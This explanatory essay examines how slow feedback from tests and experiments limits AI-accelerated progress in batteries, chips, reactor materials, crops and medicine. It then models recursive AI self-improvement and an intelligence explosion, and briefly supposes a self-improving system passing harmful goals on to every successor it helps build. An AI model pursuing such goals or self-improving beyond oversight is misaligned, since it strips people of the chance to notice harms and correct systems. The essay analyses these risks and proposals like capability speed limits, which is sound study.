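For a chip, manufacturing takes longer than the life test. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the average time in the factory at about 12 weeks in 2021, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order and spends part of that time waiting in queues. Factories can speed up a few priority wafers by moving them to the front of each queue, but the other wafers then wait longer. Better simulation helps engineers catch design errors before manufacturing, which avoids repeat trips through the factory.

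Materials used inside a nuclear reactor take longer to test. Neutrons knock atoms out of place, and over the years the metal can swell and become brittle. Developing and qualifying a new reactor fuel or core material has typically taken around 20 years, partly because samples have to spend years in a test reactor and then cool before anyone can examine them.

Beams of ions (charged atoms) can do similar damage in days. Gary Was and colleagues (2014) compared two pieces from the same batch of steel. One had reached 155 displacements per atom after years in a test reactor. The researchers bombarded the other with iron ions until it reached 188, which takes just over two days at a typical beam rate of 0.001 displacements per atom per second. The two pieces swelled by nearly the same amount, and other changes to the steel's fine structure agreed to within a factor of two.

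To adjust for known differences, the researchers ran the ion test 17 °C hotter, because faster damage leaves atoms less time to move back into place, and added helium, which neutrons create inside the steel but iron ions don't. Ions penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, which is enough to compare many alloys quickly but not to measure how a full-sized part cracks under load. The best candidates therefore still need years in a reactor, and the small number of such reactors limits how many samples can be irradiated at the same time.

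### Crops

Breeders can speed up plant growth with extra light, but not with high heat, because plants survive only a narrow range of temperatures. A new wheat variety usually takes about ten years to get from the first cross to farmers' fields, and breeders spend roughly half of that time growing successive generations until the plants breed true. Watson and colleagues (2018) kept spring wheat, barley, chickpeas and peas under lamps for 22 hours a day and got up to six generations a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse.

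Breeders can make plants mature quickly under lamps, but they still have to measure yield in the field. They can test many sites at once to sample different soils and climates, but sites in the same region share each year's drought or wet summer, so official trials in Britain run for at least two years. Growing a second crop in the other hemisphere can save some months, although results from Chile may not predict how a variety will do in Scotland. AI can predict yield from a plant's DNA and so reduce the number of candidates, but breeders must wait for another season to see how those candidates do in different weather. Diseases also evolve to attack a variety after farmers have adopted it.

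### Released organisms

The benefits of releasing an organism can appear within a few years. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, researchers released mosquitoes carrying Wolbachia, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. They divided the city into 24 areas and chose 12 at random for the releases, which began in 2017. By 2020 they had enough cases to show that dengue incidence was 77% lower in the treated areas (Utarini et al., 2021).

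Harm to an ecosystem can take far longer to appear. Kowarik (1995) studied 184 tree and shrub species that people had brought to Brandenburg, Germany, and that later spread on their own. They began spreading an average of 147 years after they arrived. Some of that delay reflects gaps in old records. Trees also reproduce slowly, so insects or microbes could spread much sooner.

Biologists try to avoid the wait with feeding tests. Before they release an insect to control a weed, they offer it dozens of related plants in quarantine to see what else it eats. These tests can answer part of the question quickly. In 1957 officials released a cactus-eating moth on the Caribbean island of Nevis, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it threatens native prickly pears. A feeding test would have shown within months that the moth could eat them, though it took 32 years to reach them.

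Such releases have been safer than the famous disasters suggest. Suckling and Sforza (2014) found no known serious effects on other plants for more than 99% of the 512 agents released against weeds. But these agents were mostly insects and other natural enemies with known diets, so their record is weaker evidence about an organism with an engineered trait that has no close precedent.

### Schools, jobs and neighbourhoods

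Between 1994 and 1998, the US government offered randomly chosen families in public housing a voucher to move to a less poor neighbourhood. Early follow-ups found little effect on parents' earnings or children's test scores. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) later found that children who had moved before age 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families were not offered a voucher.

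Studying more families would have made that result more precise but not much earlier, since the children still had to grow up. Researchers could have got an answer sooner from the children who were already teenagers when they moved, because they started work first. But the teenagers gained nothing from moving and may have lost a little, so that answer would have been wrong for the younger children.

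Adults' careers are easier to forecast. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019) combined several early outcomes into a single forecast, called a surrogate index, and tested it on a Californian job-training programme. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect over nine years, which cuts the wait to a sixth. The forecast can still be wrong if the early outcomes miss part of the programme's effect, as test scores did in the housing experiment and bone density did for fluoride.

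### Human ageing

Researchers who study ageing often use mice, which live for two or three years. Even mouse studies can be slow, and Blekhman notes that some give no useful result until the animals have aged. Harrison and colleagues (2009) gave mice the drug rapamycin from the age of 20 months and found that it extended life by 9% in males and 14% in females. Such an experiment takes a few years, but its results may not hold in longer-lived animals. Eating less, for example, greatly extends the lives of many laboratory mice. Two American trials tested this in rhesus monkeys for more than 20 years, and their first results conflicted on whether it extended life at all.

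In people, the wait for results depends heavily on the age at which treatment starts. A trial needs about 840 deaths to detect a 20% cut in the death rate, according to the formula for counting events in drug trials. About 5% of 80-year-olds die within a year, so a trial of 10,000 people that age would reach 840 deaths in just under two years. The same trial in 40-year-olds, about 0.2% of whom die within a year, would take about 19 years, assuming that death rates double every eight years.

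With 100,000 people aged 40, the formula gives about four years. As with osteoporosis drugs, this estimate is too short if the benefit builds up slowly.

### The fields compared

The ceilings in the table are rough estimates. Each is the time a project typically takes today divided by the duration of the shortest valid test, assuming all other work takes no time.

| Field | Shortest honest test | What sets it | Best known substitute | Estimated ceiling on the speed-up |
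|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Minutes to hours for a Lean proof | Computing time | None needed | 100 or more |
| Software | Seconds to days; years for some hidden faults | Running time, unforeseen conditions | Simulation, automated searches for flaws | 100 or more for ordinary features, unknown for hidden faults |
| New battery material | 1.4 years | Chemical ageing at a safe test temperature | Prediction from early cycles | 10 |
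| Computer chips | 14 weeks | Factory steps, then a life test | Simulation of the design | 7 |
| Reactor materials | About 5 years | Neutron dose | Ion beams | 4 |
| Wheat | 3 years | Generations and field seasons | Long days under lamps, prediction from DNA | 3 |
| Drugs against ageing | 3 years if people start at 80, 20 if they start at 40 (with early trials) | Death rates | Mice, ageing clocks | 6 or 2 |
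| Policies for children | 10 to 20 years | Growing up | Forecasts from early outcomes | Close to 1 (about 6 for adult job training) |
| Released organisms | 3 years for benefits, decades for some harms | Reproduction and spread | Feeding tests in quarantine | Close to 1 for slow harms |

Suppose the battery now takes 15 years to develop, the middle of the range in *AI4X Roadmap*, and has to last ten years at 25 °C. Heating it to 55 °C makes it age about 7.1 times faster in storage, so the storage test takes 10/7.1, or about 1.4 years. Engineers can charge and discharge other cells around the clock during that test. The ceiling on the speed-up is therefore 15/1.4, or about 10. This is close to the psoriasis pill's 10.7, though the delays have different causes.

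Growing six generations of wheat under lamps takes one year, and two seasons of field trials take two more. Wheat breeding would then take three years instead of ten, a 3.3-fold speed-up.

Duraisamy estimates that AI could speed up commercial aviation by a factor of only 1.4, because he thinks it could address about 30% of what slows the field down. The other 70% includes building factories, convincing regulators, retraining pilots and replacing fleets. None of these is a test in the sense used here, and people could do some of them faster, as they did for vaccines in 2020. If similar obstacles remain in the other fields, real speed-ups there could also fall far below the ceilings.

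New test methods can also raise the ceiling on how much AI can speed up the work. An ordinary glasshouse grows two generations of wheat a year, so the six generations would take three years and the ceiling would be 2. Keeping the lamps on for 22 hours a day cut that time to one year and raised the ceiling to 3.3.

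## Do feedback delays rule out an intelligence explosion?

AI could set off an intelligence explosion because a better AI system can help to build its successor, whereas a better wheat variety doesn't help breeders develop the next one any faster. In September 2026, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and 20 other researchers warned in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that such an explosion could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They cite figures from Anthropic, whose AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier.

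According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see such figures as early signs of a self-improvement loop, while others see ordinary tool use, comparable to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

### The growth equation

Models of this loop often start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress per month. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

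Once AI does all the research, effort grows with the software, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is a constant that depends partly on how much computing hardware is available. If λ is smaller than β, percentage growth slows down as A rises. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, growth is singular, which means that A reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is

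T* = 1 / ((λ − β) × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li and colleagues illustrate this with central estimates from Chan's paper of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is then 1.386. If software quality initially doubles every 4.5 months, g is 0.154 per month and A reaches infinity after 16.7 months. Chan and colleagues treat that date as the point where the equation stops being valid, and don't expect infinite progress. The equation could still describe a very large rise in capability before then.

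The value of r is uncertain. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Li and colleagues cite another estimate with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Both ranges include values below 1, where progress would gradually slow even with no feedback delay.

### Why each turn of the loop would have to get shorter

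The growth equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord drops this assumption in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In his model, AI improves in separate steps. The system after n turns of the loop has quality Aₙ, and the next turn adds some finite amount f(Aₙ):

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

However fast f grows, a finite number of finite additions never makes A infinite. Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many turns of the loop before some date. If the nth turn has generation time Tₙ, this is possible only if the sum

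T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

is finite. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular exactly when this sum is finite and A rises without limit.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double their computers' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continued forever, all the doublings together would take four years. But if successive turns took 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit. A would then never reach infinity in a finite time, even though the length of each turn would shrink toward zero.

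The size of each improvement hardly affects whether growth reaches a singularity. In an example from Ord, generation times shrink as 1/n and each turn multiplies A by 2^A, which produces extremely fast growth but no singularity. If generation times instead shrink as 1/n^1.01, adding just 1/n to A on the nth turn is enough to produce one.

Any lower limit on generation time therefore rules out singular growth. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 a year. Ord thinks such a limit is very likely. An AI system can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but developing better ways to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. He expects the very fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the system changes.

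But a floor may take effect too late to matter much in practice. Suppose the first turn takes a year, each later turn is 10% shorter than the one before, and every turn doubles A. Without a floor, A would become infinite after ten years. A floor of one month changes nothing for the first 24 turns, which take 9.2 years and multiply A by about 17 million. After that, A doubles every month.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go roughly like this. Growth would at first be exponential at human speed, and its rate would rise as AI took over the research. Once generation times stopped falling, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and it would level off as AI approached some limit on its capability.

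Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. If A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, A would grow by a factor of roughly e^(0.05t²) over t months. That factor is always finite, but after two years it is about three trillion.

### What a fixed delay does to the growth equation

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a delay to the growth equation. They assume that an improvement adds to research effort only after a deployment time D. Progress at time t then depends on the AI researchers that were available at time t − D:

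dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1 − β) × A(t − D)^λ

With a fixed delay D, the AI workforce during any period of length D depends only on software from the period before. If the software level A was finite in that earlier period, the workforce is finite in this one and can make only a finite amount of progress. The same reasoning applies to every later period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore prevents a singularity, whatever the value of r.

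If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in every period of length D, so it doubles every

D × ln 2 / ln r

With D at three months and r at 1.386, that is about 6.4 months. The logarithm measures A's growth in orders of magnitude, so if the logarithm keeps doubling, A goes from 10 times its starting value to 100 times, then 10,000 times, then 100 million times.

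Suppose every improvement in AI had to wait 4.2 years, the median time from approval to a first safety action in Downing's study of new drugs. No AI company faces such a rule, but under it the logarithm of A would double about every 8.9 years.

The long-run rule doesn't show how quickly growth picks up, so the next table gives numerical solutions to the equation. In all three cases, software initially improves at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

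| Delay in the loop | A reaches 10 times its starting value | A reaches 1,000 times | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 15.5 months | Infinite at 16.7 months |
| 3 months | 16 months | 33 months | Log A doubles every 6.4 months |
| 4.2 years (hypothetical) | 4.7 years | 12.4 years | Log A doubles every 8.9 years |

A three-month delay makes an infinite result finite, but it only doubles the wait for a thousandfold improvement. With a delay as long as those in drug safety, the same improvement would take more than a decade.

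Li's proof requires the delay to apply to all the feedback, so it doesn't cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel. For instance, if AI could keep improving itself by rewriting the tools around it, the time needed to train a new model would not limit that part of the loop. Ord's expectation that such fast loops soon run out of improvements would then matter a great deal.

### Which delays are inside the loop?

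To develop its next model, an AI company has to wait for experiments, training runs and tests of the finished model, but not to find out whether a drug approved last year will damage the retina. If it needs better chips, it also has to wait for factories to make them. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops by which of these delays they involve.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone produces accelerating progress | Room for improvement |
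|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and produce the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵ times |

The last column refers to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. The researchers call these figures very rough, and the probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The researchers estimate a 75% chance of accelerating progress if the software and chip-technology loops run together, and a 90% chance if all three loops do.

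The loop with the shortest delay is therefore also the least likely to keep accelerating by itself. If software research runs into steeply diminishing returns, further acceleration would depend on new chips and factories, which involve delays of many months or years. Forethought considers such a gradual scenario plausible, with progress starting at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becoming extremely fast only later.

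A loop with a longer delay can grow just as fast in the long run if its returns are higher. By Li's formula, a loop with a delay of 6.4 months and returns of r = 2 grows as fast as one with a delay of three months and r = 1.386. Returns to chip research have historically been high, with each doubling of research inputs producing roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. Forethought expects a smaller gain from more thinking alone, since those inputs included more than researchers' time.

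### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Training a new model takes three months today, and AI research could shorten that. Better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they could keep doing so, and that AI progress could continue to accelerate despite the need to train new models.

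Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Leading models still take months to train because companies have used these gains, along with more chips, to build better models instead of finishing sooner.

A company could divide the gains between shorter training and better models. Suppose each new generation of software makes training three times as efficient. The company could use a factor of two to halve the training time and the remaining factor of 1.5 to build a better model. Training times would then be 3 months, 1.5 months, 3 weeks and so on, so an infinite number of generations would take six months in total. By Ord's theorem, this would be singular growth.

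Long before then, the company would run into steps that don't get shorter. After seven halvings, a 90-day training run would take less than 17 hours. If testing each model still took a week, the generation time would have fallen from 97 days to just under eight, and even instant training could not bring it below seven. By Amdahl's law, the loop could therefore speed up by a factor of at most about 14. Some research steps also have to happen one after another, as Chan and his co-authors note, so adding more AI researchers in parallel can't shorten them.

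Forethought puts the theoretical limit on AI progress at about 100 times its recent speed, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. At that rate, the software loop would use up its 12 orders of magnitude of available gains, or about 40 doublings, in about 40 days, less than half the time one training run takes today. AI progress could come close to that speed only if training became far quicker or if most improvements didn't require a new model.

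### Experiments need chips

Most of the computing in AI research goes into experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000 and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments, and many good ideas would have to wait to be tested.

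Unlike the ten-year wait for a slow cancer, this is a shortage of capacity, so more chips would shorten the queue. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which is fast by most standards but much slower than software can be copied. Choosing experiments better would also help, because a very good researcher may need far fewer of them. One of the main disagreements in this debate is how well extra thinking can replace extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one study they found on the question, which used changes in prices and wages, was inconclusive.

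New algorithms may also be useful only with more chips. One study they cite found that better training algorithms made frontier-sized runs 2.5 times as efficient each year, but small runs only 1.5 times. In the extreme case, AI researchers would exhaust the gains possible on existing hardware and have to wait for new chips, so the software loop would take on the delays of the hardware loops. But the researchers point out that the pattern could also have arisen because AI companies kept getting more chips, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that work well on a fixed number.

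### Is the loop strong enough yet?

A short generation time produces an explosion only if each generation speeds up research enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much is enough by multiplying three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves for a given increase in research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software is more efficient

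Progress accelerates without outside help if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. The first corresponds to r, which they set at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

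The researchers estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think a fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would have added only 4.4%.

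This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not strong enough on average over that period, but weaker evidence about late 2026. The researchers think each point has recently added more than it used to, and the rise from 1% to 26% in Anthropic's mostly unsupervised research came after the survey. The threshold is also uncertain. If r is 1.386, as in Li's illustration, each point needs to add only about 11%.

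Forecasters disagree widely. The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He thinks this would compress so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best human experts in every field by 2030.

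### Fast feedback may produce uneven abilities

AI research is unusually easy to automate because researchers can run code immediately and measure the results. Chan's paper makes the same point, according to Dong Jing's 2026 report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Dong writes that AI research involves much less waiting for real-world feedback than chemistry, biology or manufacturing.

But the abilities AI needs to improve algorithms may not be the ones it needs to do useful work across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind narrow and the second broad. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the software loop to accelerate, so AI could become extremely good at programming and mathematics while its other abilities improved slowly for lack of suitable data.

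Ord raises a similar concern about how companies train AI. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. A programming task can produce a reward within seconds, but nobody can score a prediction about cancers appearing ten years after a gene therapy until those years have passed. An AI system would have to learn to make such predictions from old cases or from quicker tasks that call for similar skills.

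Some people think data matters even more than this. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress really comes from better data. If he is right, software progress might slow once AI had learned what it could from existing records and automatic tests. Further progress would then depend partly on how fast people and machines could collect new data from the world.

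The need for real-world data that is slow to collect does not necessarily stop the software loop. AI can help build its own training tasks, and a system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples. Its successors could then make much better use of the little real-world data available. Nobody has shown how far this can go, so slow data is a good reason to expect uneven progress but not to rule out a software intelligence explosion.

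### Speed is dangerous without a singularity

Ord stresses that his argument against singular growth doesn't mean self-improving AI is safe. Automation might make AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of its growth curve. According to Dong, Chan and his co-authors calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI research becomes fully automated and returns stay high enough.

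Ord also worries about large jumps in capability from one model to the next. If capabilities rise gradually, people can learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before anyone builds much stronger ones. Large jumps would remove that opportunity and increase the most advanced company's lead over a rival a few months behind. A system with harmful goals could also pass those goals on to every system it helped to build.

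Larger steps would also make an explosion harder to recognise in time. Using a version of their model without a delay, Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer would need to tell accelerating progress from steady growth with a 5% risk of error. If progress came in steps of 1%, the observer would need about 6.6 months on average, leaving another ten months before the singularity. If each step doubled the quality of the software, the observer would need more than 17 months, leaving less than two.

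A deliberate delay is one possible response. Chan and his co-authors suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. Ord mentions compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. In Li's model, lengthening the delay from three months to six would increase the doubling time of log A from 6.4 months to 12.7. But a minimum time between models would not limit how much better each one was. A limit on capability growth would address this if regulators could measure capabilities well enough to enforce it.

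Slow feedback from the rest of the world offers no such protection, because AI companies don't have to wait for it. If a new model causes a harm that takes a year of use to appear, and companies release a new generation every three months, people will be using its fourth successor by the time anyone notices. If AI research is also running ten times faster than before, that successor will reflect ten more years of progress at the old pace.

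## Would the slow fields hold back technology and the economy as a whole?

AI companies can build their next model without waiting for a drug trial, so AI could improve very quickly while hospitals, farms and factories change slowly. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the fast fields will speed up the rest of the economy or the slow ones will hold it back.

### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better computers could not have made up for that. The economist Charles Jones uses the accident to explain why AI might raise growth only slowly, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He points out that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The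 US economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), turned this idea into a model of automation. They built on William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with rapid improvement, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, such as many services, take up more of it. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

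For two equally important tasks, the standard formula is

Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of each task that people and machines get done, and Y is total output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace the other. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the other and σ is 0.3, people use about 3% more of it relative to the other. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(X₁ × X₂).)

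Suppose both tasks start at 1. AI then improves the first and leaves the second unchanged.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if the first task improves 1,000-fold | Output if it improves 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 359 | about 354,000 |

When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the unimproved task soon limits output. Output keeps rising when σ is above 1, because people can use more of the improved task in place of the other.

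*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of 0.3 for σ. Part of its evidence comes from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of those studies favours an elasticity of 0.3, and two more recent papers found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Other evidence comes from computers, whose share of the income earned in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power had become vastly more abundant. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have pushed that share up.

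Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, unlimited perfect software would raise GDP by only about 1%. With the same σ, if AI did half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP, and did it infinitely well, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

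These figures leave out what the displaced workers would do next. If they moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the existing workers, labour in those jobs would double and GDP would rise by nearly half. That is still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, but more than twice the original estimate.

The researchers' simulations of future growth do let labour move. In one, machines keep improving relative to people as they have across private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without acceleration. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks always need people,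 growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

The difference between the simulations comes from how much faster machines improve than people, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti put the gap at no less than 3.6 percentage points a year for private business. They relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate what share of tasks machines had taken over at different dates, a step they call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

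Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. But people who accept weak links can still expect very fast growth if they think AI will soon take over the slow tasks too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios it discusses, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

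*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates tasks that may be impossible to automate at any price from tasks that are only very expensive to automate. If computing power is unlimited, its argument for a lasting role for human labour holds only if machines can never do at least one essential physical task. Waiting ten years to see whether a gene therapy causes cancer is impossible to automate in a similar sense. But a long wait differs from a shortage of workers, because researchers can start many ten-year studies in the same year.

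Weak links may also slow AI's benefits more than they protect people from its harms. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more ideas, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can limit progress when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

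He still thinks intelligence would help biology a great deal. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and many of them are new tools. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

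Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others finish. His essay already allows for feedback delays, so the dispute is about how long they are.

Amodei's figure for developing a drug is about one year from start to finish, so five to ten years would be enough for the few attempts needed. But an osteoporosis drug whose trial has to count fractures would take at least five years even if all other work were instantaneous, so the same period would allow only one or two attempts. Amodei also suggests that people might live to 150. No ten-year study could show that directly, and he says that reliable markers of ageing may be what researchers need most. The ageing clocks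 available so far aren't reliable enough.

Amodei has since paid more attention to regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he says that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and warns that AI could overload it with new candidates. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of toxicity, better ways of choosing doses, or new surrogate endpoints. The FDA's process for accepting bone density as a surrogate endpoint took seven years, so deciding early could save years, but only where the predictions turn out to be accurate.

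Others doubt that medicine's main shortage is intelligence. Jacob Trefethen, who funds medical research, has argued that AI could help lead to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, but not suddenly. In 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI, described several bottlenecks in cancer research. A biopsy shows a few cells at one moment, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells evolve. Much of the existing data sits in old notebooks or obsolete file formats. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe said nobody knows how to clean it up, or whether that is possible.

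Better organisation and better instruments could solve some of these problems, and AI could help with both. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, expects superintelligence and better hardware to make robotic laboratories more practical. But neither robots nor better instruments can speed up a measurement of how long a primate lives.

### Is progress an average or a weakest link?

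In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend the forecast to technology as a whole. They think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade, most of it in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation. They expect particle physics and drug development to speed up less.

They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of all human researchers, or about ten million-fold in ten years. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which is still only about a thousandth of the projected growth.

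Whether the margin is large enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In the two-task formula, X₁ can stand for thinking and X₂ for experiments. If the number of experiments stays the same and σ is 1, a 360,000-fold increase in thinking has the same effect as a 600-fold increase in both, so a ten-million-fold increase is more than enough. If σ is 0.5 instead, no amount of extra thinking can more than double research output. Running ten times as many experiments would raise that limit to a 20-fold increase, which is still far below 600-fold.

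MacAskill and Moorhouse have good reasons to expect more substitution than this. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human research into designing the best ones and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data, and robots could eventually run more experiments. Nobody has measured σ for research in general, and it probably varies a lot between fields. For example, choosing one experiment well can save a chemist from running fifty bad ones, but drug researchers still have to wait for late side effects to appear, however carefully they think about the drug.

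They also argue that slow fields can't prevent a century of progress in a decade, because overall progress is an average across fields. If half of all fields stayed at their present speed, the other half would have to go 19 times faster to bring the average to ten times the present speed. That is a large increase, but it is possible if mathematics, software and simulation-heavy sciences account for enough of the total.

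An average suits the paper's purpose, which is to warn governments about new weapons, new forms of surveillance and other challenges arriving in quick succession. A breakthrough in one field can create such a challenge even if medicine makes no progress. An average is a worse guide to how much people's lives improve, because advances in mathematics don't make up for the lack of a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

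### Why new technologies spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that after a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products from it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan describes limits on the speed of each stage and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

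His historical comparison is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest of the building as it was. The motors worked from the start, but much of the gain came decades later, after owners learned to put a small motor on each machine and rearrange the factory around the flow of work.

Safety slows adoption further. Prospect describes the pair's work on hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis and often fail in real use. It also cites self-driving cars, which took much longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

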